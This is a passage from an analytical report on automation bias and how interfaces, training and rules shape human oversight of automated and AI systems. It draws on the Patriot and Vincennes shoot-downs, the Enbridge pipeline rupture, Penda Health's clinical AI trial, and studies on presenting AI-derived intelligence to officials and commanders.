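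The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming directly towards them. They queried it using identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They fired when they received no answer.

| What the crew had | What they lacked |
|---|---|
| A symbol for an anti-radiation missile | A sign of how broad the computer's criteria were: they covered such missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them |
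| No reply to the IFF query | The knowledge that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, and the codes for a second type of query |
| Radio contact through a neighbouring battery | A direct link to headquarters and a wider picture of the air traffic |

The lack of a reply could have meant an enemy missile, a friendly aircraft with broken IFF, or a friendly aircraft that would have answered the other type of query. The crew couldn't tell which from that alone.

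The Tornado's crew had a similar problem. They had checked their IFF switches, but the most likely fault was a power failure, and some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. The crew could follow the procedures for flying with broken IFF only if they knew it was broken. Without a warning, they had no reason to suspect a fault, and the Patriot crew took the missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and an IFF check between each aircraft and a controller after take-off.

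The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused more on generic threats than on Iraqi ones or false alarms. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence describes them as fully trained, and both could be true.

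Researchers often treat the 2003 shoot-downs as examples of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues quote one who said Patriot's operators showed "unwarranted and uncritical trust". The label fits the Tornado case only loosely, because the Patriot crew had very little other information to weigh against the machine's. They also followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry lists eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the training and the missing IFF codes, but not the display.

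Two more incidents followed within days, according to a presentation at MIT by Bertuccelli (2004). On 25 March, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had illuminated it, injuring nobody. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. The system had apparently classified the jet as a ballistic missile, according to the summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense.

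The Board found that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were poorly suited to the conditions of the war. Largely automatic operation made sense for heavy missile attacks, in which a missile symbol would usually be correct. But in 30 days of war, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, which was fewer than one in 20,000 flights but nearly one in five of the 11 targets in this count. The anti-radiation missile symbol seen by the crew that shot down the Tornado may have been even less likely to be correct, since the Board mentions no Iraqi missiles of that type in its summary.

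Nobody could have known these figures in advance, but commanders could have told crews that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber enemy missiles. A short note beside the symbol, such as "no IFF reply; one code not loaded", would have taken a few seconds to read. It might not have changed the decision, but it would have shown the crew how little the missing reply meant. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training.

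### Patriot, Aegis and three tiers of cause

In a study published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships. The two have very similar settings. People can identify each radar track themselves, let the system identify it but decide themselves whether to fire, or let the system fire unless someone stops it.

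Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because crews have little time to respond to ballistic missiles. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells sailors to send as many air units as possible to a contact that doesn't reply.

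But under the same manual, they should assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short. A Navy crew with one minute to decide about a silent Tornado might therefore have fired too. Requiring a human decision doesn't solve this problem either. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement.

The Navy's approach has also failed, through underreliance on the Aegis system. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend.

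These incidents show that training and doctrine can lead people to use very similar technology in different ways, and that correct information on a display doesn't always reach the people who need it. But there are only a handful of them, 15 years apart and in different wars, so they can't establish which service's approach is safer.

Kahn and colleagues sort the causes of automation bias into three tiers:

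- **User.** People bring their own knowledge of a system and their own confidence in it. In 2016, a driver died while using Tesla's Autopilot, having watched a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.
- **Technical design.** This includes the interface. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. So many alerts followed that the pilots had great difficulty recognising that the aircraft had stalled.
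- **Organisation.** Training, procedures and incentives determine how people use a system, as with Patriot and Aegis.

The tiers help in deciding who should fix what, but a single accident usually involves more than one tier. The criteria that misclassified the Tornado were part of Patriot's design, while the Army was responsible for the training. Kahn and colleagues also exclude time pressure, workload and stress from their study, although these were important for both the Patriot and Vincennes crews.

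The Air France case involved too many warnings. Moving them all from a screen to an unobtrusive interface, such as a voice or a wristband, wouldn't help, but a system that sent fewer and better warnings might.

### How operators read the Enbridge alarms

In 2010, Enbridge's Line 6B pipeline burst at Marshall, Michigan. Its operators had far more time than the Patriot crew but still misread their display for over 17 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) examines the control room's decisions closely and lists the alarms almost minute by minute.

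Operators in Edmonton, Canada, watched pressures and alarms on a graphical interface. Separate software, the Material Balance System, compared the amount of oil entering the pipeline with the amount leaving it and raised an alarm when too much was missing. Its "5-minute" alarm signalled the largest leaks. An analyst then judged whether the alarm was valid.

Two very different events look similar on the display: a rupture, in which oil escapes, and column separation, in which the pressure falls so low that a gap forms in the column of liquid. Operators close such a gap by pumping in more oil, which is the worst thing to do if the pipe has burst.

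| Time, 25–26 July | What the operators saw or heard | How the control room read it |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 pm | Three alarms almost at once: invalid pressure, low suction pressure and a pump station shutting down | Effects of a planned shutdown that was already under way |
| By 6:03 pm | Seven more pressure alarms and a 5-minute leak alarm | Column separation; the leak alarm cleared within minutes |
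| 4:04–5:03 am | First restart: repeated leak alarms, and pressure at Marshall never above 3 pounds per square inch | Column separation that needed more oil |
| 7:20–7:52 am | Second restart: more leak alarms, and pressure never above 4 pounds per square inch | Column separation, though the operator remarked that it looked like a leak |
| 11:17 am | A gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek | A rupture |

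The two restarts released 81% of the 843,444 gallons that spilled. By the time of the report, the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

The operators discussed the leak alarms with analysts, shift leaders and a supervisor but kept reaching the wrong conclusion, so a louder alarm would not have helped much. Axios' *In AI we trust — too much* wrongly describes them as having repeatedly ignored alarms.

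The mistake was easier to make because the first leak alarm cleared without explanation. These alarms clear when a pipeline shuts down and the oil stops flowing, but two operators said they stopped worrying about the low pressure once the alarm had cleared. The analysts' supervisor told investigators that staff commonly understood why such alarms clear, but neither the operators' procedures nor the analysts' explained it. A message such as "cleared because flow stopped" would have shown that a leak was still possible. The next shift's operator took over without hearing about the alarms. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information aloud at shift changes but didn't require a written record.

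After the first restart, an analyst told his colleagues that the leak alarm was "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. The software did have that limitation, but the argument was circular. The staff were trying to find out whether they had column separation or a leak, and they dismissed evidence of a leak by assuming column separation. As long as they accepted the analyst's diagnosis, no further leak alarm could change their minds.

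The operators had other evidence that didn't depend on the leak software. Near the end of the first restart, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons in nearly an hour. The system's elevation profiles showed that column separation was unlikely at Marshall, and its history showed that leak alarms were rare on Line 6B. The NTSB found that operators hadn't checked these records to rule out a leak before accepting the analysts' explanation.

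A full graphical interface therefore didn't protect them. The analyst's spoken conclusion replaced the data, much as "Machine 4" does for the manager who reads only the chat assistant's answer. The on-call supervisor had the authority to question the analyst but, according to the NTSB, lacked the technical knowledge to do so. People, as well as machines, can present a result without its context, as this confident colleague did over the telephone.

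The staff had some reason for their first guess, though. A safety expert told Inside Climate News (*Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*) that 99 out of 100 leak-detection alarms are false, and column separation had occurred on Line 6B three times in the previous 12 months. Few of the operators had ever seen a rupture.

However, under the threshold rule described earlier, even a 1% chance of a rupture justifies keeping a pipeline shut if restarting into a rupture would do more than 99 times as much harm as a needless delay. If half of the $767 million was avoidable, a 1% chance would have justified any delay costing less than about $3.9 million. Few spills are so expensive, so this example overstates the case for stopping after every alarm. But by the second restart, the chance of a rupture was far above 1%.

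Enbridge already had rules that spared operators this calculation. If they couldn't resolve column separation within 10 minutes, they had to shut the line down. Three or more signs of a leak required an immediate shutdown and emergency notifications. The display had shown three signs by 6:03 pm. The line was already shutting down, but nobody made the notifications. During the first restart, a shift leader used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more than 10 minutes. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit.

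The staff also misread the lack of calls from the public as evidence against a rupture. At 10:16 am, a regional manager said he wasn't convinced that the pipe had burst, because nobody had phoned to report a smell. Residents had been calling the emergency services about strong odours since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for natural gas, found none and left, and dispatchers told later callers that someone had already investigated. Nobody passed the calls on to Enbridge.

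### Computer records accepted as fact

People also accept wrong computer records when no alarm is sounding and they have time to check. Axios describes a 2016 case in which a pharmacist chose the wrong drug from a computer list of similar names. A nurse noticed the discrepancy but gave the drug anyway, assuming the electronic record was right, and the patient developed heart and blood pressure problems. Unlike the Patriot crew, the nurse had evidence that the record was wrong. A field showing why the doctor had prescribed the drug might have exposed the mistake, because the reason wouldn't have matched the drug on the record.

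The UK Post Office scandal was much larger. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, as Kahn and colleagues recount. The system reported missing money, and the Post Office accepted that hundreds of its branch managers were thieves, although a software fault was a more plausible explanation. Investigators should have considered the base rate here too, because one shortfall might suggest theft, but hundreds under the same software are a reason to examine it.

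Neither system used AI. An AI-written summary of a patient's record or a branch's accounts could cause the same kind of error, with the added problem that it might read like a considered judgement.

### What accident records leave out

Unlike most accident reports, the Defense Science Board's summary includes Patriot's successes as well as its failures. Eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. For Enbridge, there is no comparable count of the alarms that operators correctly attributed to column separation. Without one, nobody can tell whether operators were careless or mostly right when they interpreted alarms that way.

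Hindsight also makes the important signal stand out. A reader of the NTSB's account knows that the 5:58 pm alarms meant a rupture. The operator, who was also responsible for three other pipelines, saw them during a shutdown that could have caused similar alarms.

It is also hard to isolate the interface's role in an accident. The Patriot crew saw a misleading symbol, had training that discouraged doubt, lacked codes and had one minute to decide. Changing any one of these might have saved the Tornado. Investigators then recommend changing several at once, so even if results later improve, no one can tell which change worked. Systems in daily use provide better evidence if the organisation records ordinary cases and withholds the system from some staff for comparison.

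### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

In 2025, Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used an assistant called AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and treat almost every kind of patient.

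AI Consult is an unobtrusive interface. When a clinician finishes part of the patient's record and moves to the next field, the software checks the notes in the background. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that she can open or ignore. A red warning appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

The design was a response to problems with an earlier version, which gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits, and Penda found many cases where they hadn't followed correct advice. The first background version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. The tick showed them that the software had finished its check, much as the Dangling String's twitching showed that it was working.

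Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The total in the abstract is 39,849 visits, but the two groups listed in the paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which visits had used the assistant, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the assistant made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

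These are relative reductions. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The benefit is substantial, but the raters still found a treatment error in roughly half of the visits with the assistant.

### How clinicians treated the warnings

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red warning unresolved. For comparison, it also ran the software in the background for clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so displaying the warnings had made almost no difference.

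Several problems contributed. The software responded too slowly when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late. Even when the patient was still in the room, clinicians who had just explained the treatment found it awkward to change their minds.

Poorly chosen warnings were another problem, and Penda found many of them before the main study. Early versions raised red warnings whenever part of a patient's history was missing. These warnings were often reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to act on all of them. In testing, acknowledging one red warning could make the software check an unfinished note and produce another. Korom and colleagues observed that when the threshold for a warning was too low, clinicians could begin to ignore the warnings.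 Clinicians have good reason to do this if most pop-ups require work that they can't do or that won't help the patient, because reading each one carefully takes time from the next patient.

Penda made the software faster, adjusted the warnings and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. It also told them how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The rate of unresolved warnings then fell to 20% among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% in the main period. Because the software and the coaching improved at around the same time, the study can't show how much each contributed.

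An unresolved warning isn't always a mistake by the clinician. The table shows how often the raters found an error in each part of the visit, by that part's final colour.

| Final colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The raters found no error in almost a third of the treatment cases left in red, so some of those clinicians may have been right to keep their decision. A hospital that tried to eliminate overrides could push its staff into following bad advice.

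The green results are more worrying for an unobtrusive interface. Raters judged that a third of the treatments with a green tick contained an error, and for tests the colours conveyed no useful information. A clinician who reads green as "correct" rather than "the software found nothing" will be wrong much more often. However, the raters were an imperfect standard, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

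The raters also saw only the notes, the same notes the assistant checks. A clinician who writes fuller notes after a prompt will appear to provide better care, even if she had already asked the right questions. This may explain part of the large improvement in history-taking, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions.

Follow-up calls did not show whether patients benefited. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the assistant group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could have been due to chance, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits. Its safety reviews found no case in which the assistant's advice had actively caused harm.

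Penda and OpenAI ran the study together. OpenAI paid for it, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis, so an independent replication would be valuable. Random assignment and raters who didn't know which group they were rating reduce the scope for bias, but some of the researchers' choices could still bias the results.

Only 36 of the 57 clinicians who had the assistant answered a survey, but all 36 said it improved their care. Their opinion is useful evidence, but they weren't always aware of how they used the tool. When Penda showed clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues, many were surprised.

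## Interviews with professional users, and official requirements

The clinicians in Nairobi read the software's warnings themselves, often while the patient was still in the room. But a minister who has to act on an intelligence finding usually reads a page that someone else wrote, and several people may have shortened the software's output before it reached that page.

### Senior officials and AI-derived intelligence

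*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is a study of how analysts should present AI-based findings to senior officials. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned it from CETaS, a security research centre at the UK's Alan Turing Institute. The researchers spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. In January 2024 they also ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to results from a fictional but technically plausible machine-learning system.

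The officials questioned these results much more closely than they usually question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other evidence to confirm the findings. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They considered an AI finding a good reason to investigate, but not enough on its own to justify a high-stakes decision.

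This looks like the opposite of automation bias, but it doesn't show that senior officials are immune. The officials knew the results came from AI. They also knew researchers were watching them, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed the officials' behavior. The study reports what officials said and asked for, but it doesn't report how often they accepted wrong findings or rejected right ones. The researchers expect officials to ask for less reassurance as they get used to AI, so the caution observed in 2024 may already have faded.

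The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who knew more led the conversation and left others out of parts of it. One participant knew so little about AI that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Only a minority asked how developers had trained and tested the model, or how it had performed in the past.

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting technical information in layers. Anyone should be able to understand the final report, and details of the system's performance and limits should be available on request, perhaps in an annex. They also suggest basic training for officials and short expert briefings just before important meetings.

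The exercise gives some reason to doubt that an annex would reach the people who need it most. An official who already understands error rates is more likely to ask for them than one who feels lost. In the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, most people never opened a source. A briefing is better in this respect because the expert can raise a limitation that nobody has asked about, but the proposed briefings are optional.

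### How a model's limits get lost

Hughes and colleagues describe how analysts could turn technical information into a few words for a minister, a process they call "dimensionality reduction". The analyst starts with several measures of the model's errors, along with information about its origin and training data. She reduces these to two judgements, one of the model's accuracy and one of its past consistency, then combines them into a single rating of statistical confidence.

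That rating helps her choose the report's wording. British analysts use a Probability Yardstick, which ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, and state their confidence in the analysis separately. A fixed scale is less ambiguous than an ordinary hedge, but it can't restore information the analyst lost when she combined the measures.

Suppose that a foreign state secretly runs 1,000 social media accounts, and two models search for them. Recall is the share of those accounts that a model finds. Precision is the share of the accounts it flags that really belong to the foreign state. Model A has 90% recall and 50% precision, while Model B has 50% recall and 90% precision. A common way to combine the two measures is the F1 score:

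$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2(0.5)(0.9)}{0.5 + 0.9} \approx 0.64$$

Both models score 0.64, but they make very different mistakes.

| | Accounts flagged | Foreign accounts found | Genuine users flagged | Foreign accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,800 | 900 | 900 | 100 |
| Model B | 556 | 500 | 56 | 500 |

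An official who wants a network to suspend the accounts should prefer Model B, because Model A's list would also get 900 genuine users suspended. If she wants to know whether the campaign is small enough to ignore, Model A is better, because Model B misses half of it. Hughes and colleagues don't prescribe this formula, but any single rating can hide the same difference. An analyst can account for this difference only if she knows what decision the official has to make.

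The official can therefore be misled even if nobody has written anything false. The analyst knows that Model B misses half of the foreign accounts. A colleague who combines her work with other sources writes that confidence in the finding is moderate. The minister reads that a foreign state is probably running about 500 accounts, and doesn't learn that the real number is about 1,000.

Intelligence services had this problem long before they used AI. The Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgements before the Iraq war didn't properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. The government responded by creating a body to set standards for analysts. Those standards require intelligence work to be clear, comprehensive and timely, among other things, and these three requirements can conflict. One person Hughes and colleagues interviewed thought a report had gone wrong if it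 "requires any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader". On that view, the main text would have to leave out the recall and precision of the two models, although the minister needs to know what they imply.

A confidence rating can also go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data became less like the training data. Adding the date of a model's last test would take only a few words.

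Participants generally agreed that most final reports need to say only that analysts used AI, and minor uses may not need a label. This restraint makes sense because details about a tool could lead officials to give it too much weight and ignore other sources.

Some uses of AI that seem minor can affect everything else in the report. Suppose software selects 200 documents out of two million for an analyst. She may see no need to mention the software, since she reads all 200 herself. But if it chose documents that resemble an earlier AI finding, they will tend to confirm that finding. The officials in the exercise wanted corroboration, and they would probably count these documents as independent support. A useful label would describe how the analyst found the supporting evidence.

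### What operators need to see

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) deals with people who supervise machines directly. Puscas wrote the study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and interviewed eight experts, including Endsley. The study reflects what specialists in design and human factors think operators need, more than what operators themselves reported.

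Puscas draws on earlier research to identify three requirements for controlling an autonomous system. Operators must be able to observe its status, predict how it will behave, and influence what it does. An interface can meet one requirement and fail another. The Patriot crew, for example, could see the symbol for an anti-radiation missile but not how broadly the computer defined one.

Official documents often call for interfaces that are clear or easy to understand. Puscas warns that designers can misread this as a demand for simplicity, and several of her experts thought a simple display only hides a system's complexity. Hiding some complexity can help, though. Operators of reconnaissance drones told researchers they wanted to "fly the camera", so designers removed direct control of the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The operators' job was to get the right picture, and they could see at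 once if the camera was pointing the wrong way. But if a display hides the reasons for identifying a target, the operator may see no sign of a mistake.

Adding a percentage doesn't necessarily solve this. Puscas asks whether an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target is high enough for an operator to attack, what the other 13% means, and whether the display should show certainty or uncertainty. One expert, Matthew Johnson, dismissed such displays as AI that "mimics a relationship with the human via numbers".

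This criticism goes a little too far, since a model's own probabilities can help to separate right answers from wrong ones. But a probability alone isn't enough to justify an attack. Under the threshold rule, an 87% probability would justify attacking only if a wrongful attack did less than 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, times as much harm as failing to attack a real target. The model would also have to be right about 87% of the time when it reports 87% in similar conditions. Even then, the law may forbid the attack, whatever the ratio of harms.

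Another expert, Mennatallah El-Assady, suggested that a system should be able to tell its operator "I do not know" or ask for help. Such a message would suit a voice interface or a small display because it is short and calls for a definite response, but it wouldn't help when the system is confidently wrong.

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 report for commanders, considers whether a system has a well-defined purpose, whether its data support its conclusions, and how well people and the machine work together. Like Hughes and colleagues, CSET wants users to know where the data are weak and how uncertain the conclusions are, and, like Puscas, under what conditions a system works badly. All three studies treat training as necessary, because even a good display is of little use to someone who can't interpret it.

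This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the studies draw on some of the same research and none of them measures operators' mistakes. Reviews of the same accident can also reach opposite conclusions. Puscas attributes the Vincennes shoot-down partly to too much trust in Aegis, while Kahn and colleagues blame the crew for not using the correct information Aegis displayed.

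### Brief answers for commanders

The risk of showing someone a text can depend on what they already know. CSET gives the example of a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer, who may notice a missing warning sign or an invented fact because she knows the subject and the sources. A senior commander would lack that background and need more context, but he would probably have less time to read it or check the summary.

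Conversational interfaces can make this worse. CSET warns that chatbots seem able to do anything, even when they can't, and that operators are likely to use them for tasks nobody has tested. A chat box looks the same whatever the question, and its answer may be just as fluent, whereas a dashboard built for supply planning would look wrong for predicting an uprising.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), by four of the researchers behind that report, compares two ways to present a forecast. A system could state that there is a 90% chance of an uprising, or that social unrest followed in 90% of the cases where particular warning signs appeared, naming the signs and the period. The researchers prefer the second version because it describes a past pattern and leaves the prediction to the commander.

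The longer version also lets her check whether the warning signs are really present and whether the earlier cases resemble this one. It would be better still if it included the number of cases, since 90% could mean nine out of ten or 180 out of 200. If it meant nine out of ten, and the ten cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Probasco and colleagues point out that there are at most a few hundred past uprisings to learn from, so small samples are likely.

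However, more information can arrive too late. Probasco and colleagues mention a rule, associated with the American general Colin Powell, that a commander should have at least 40% of the information about a situation before deciding but shouldn't wait for more than 70%. Nobody can measure those percentages, but the rule helps explain why a commander might not open an annex.

As with the maintenance assistant, the short version could include any limitation that might reverse the decision, with the rest in the annex. One of CSET's examples is software that detects public feeling in only one dialect of Arabic. A report based on it could read, "Unrest is likely, but we haven't tested the software on this dialect." A commander who hears that might ask for another source. The analyst has to know the model's weaknesses and the commander's options to write that sentence, so she needs to talk with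 the commander before she writes the report.

Putting a limitation in an annex can also shift the blame for a mistake to the system's user. Puscas raises the possibility that a fully transparent system would leave its operator with all the responsibility when something goes wrong. An organisation could similarly say that the commander should have read page 40 of an annex. Whether she had a realistic chance to read it matters more than whether it was available.

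### What official rules require

Official rules for military interfaces require much less than these studies recommend. According to Puscas, the US Department of Defense set three requirements in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

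A screen with the words "target identified", a green status light and a stop button could meet all three requirements if they are read narrowly. It would show the operator that the machine was working, but not how certain the identification was, how old the data were or what else the target might be. In 2019, a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons also listed "readily understandable human-machine interfaces" among possible safeguards, but did not define what operators should understand.

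The US directive also leaves out most of the systems considered here. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it doesn't cover AI that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks possible courses of action. The directive's interface requirements could therefore apply to the weapon an officer uses but not to the system that recommended the target.

Even a good interface depends on how an organisation uses it. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports that people extensively reviewed the output of Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems, before October 2023, but that the organisation afterwards stopped checking the results one by one. That policy change could have removed the human check without any change to the interface.

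The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the problem, because Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output correctly, override it and stay aware of this bias. Awareness may not be enough, since training about the errors it causes didn't reduce omission errors in Skitka's second experiment. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't protect the reader of an intelligence report or the crew of a Patriot battery.

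CSET's recommendations deal more with how organisations work than with screen design. Commanders would decide when and where their forces may use a system, operators would train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination. Units would need regular certification, and a designated officer would record the system's flaws and users' mistakes. If that officer also recorded what was on the screen each time someone accepted or rejected a result, the armed forces could begin to measure how often people make these errors, which interviews can't show.
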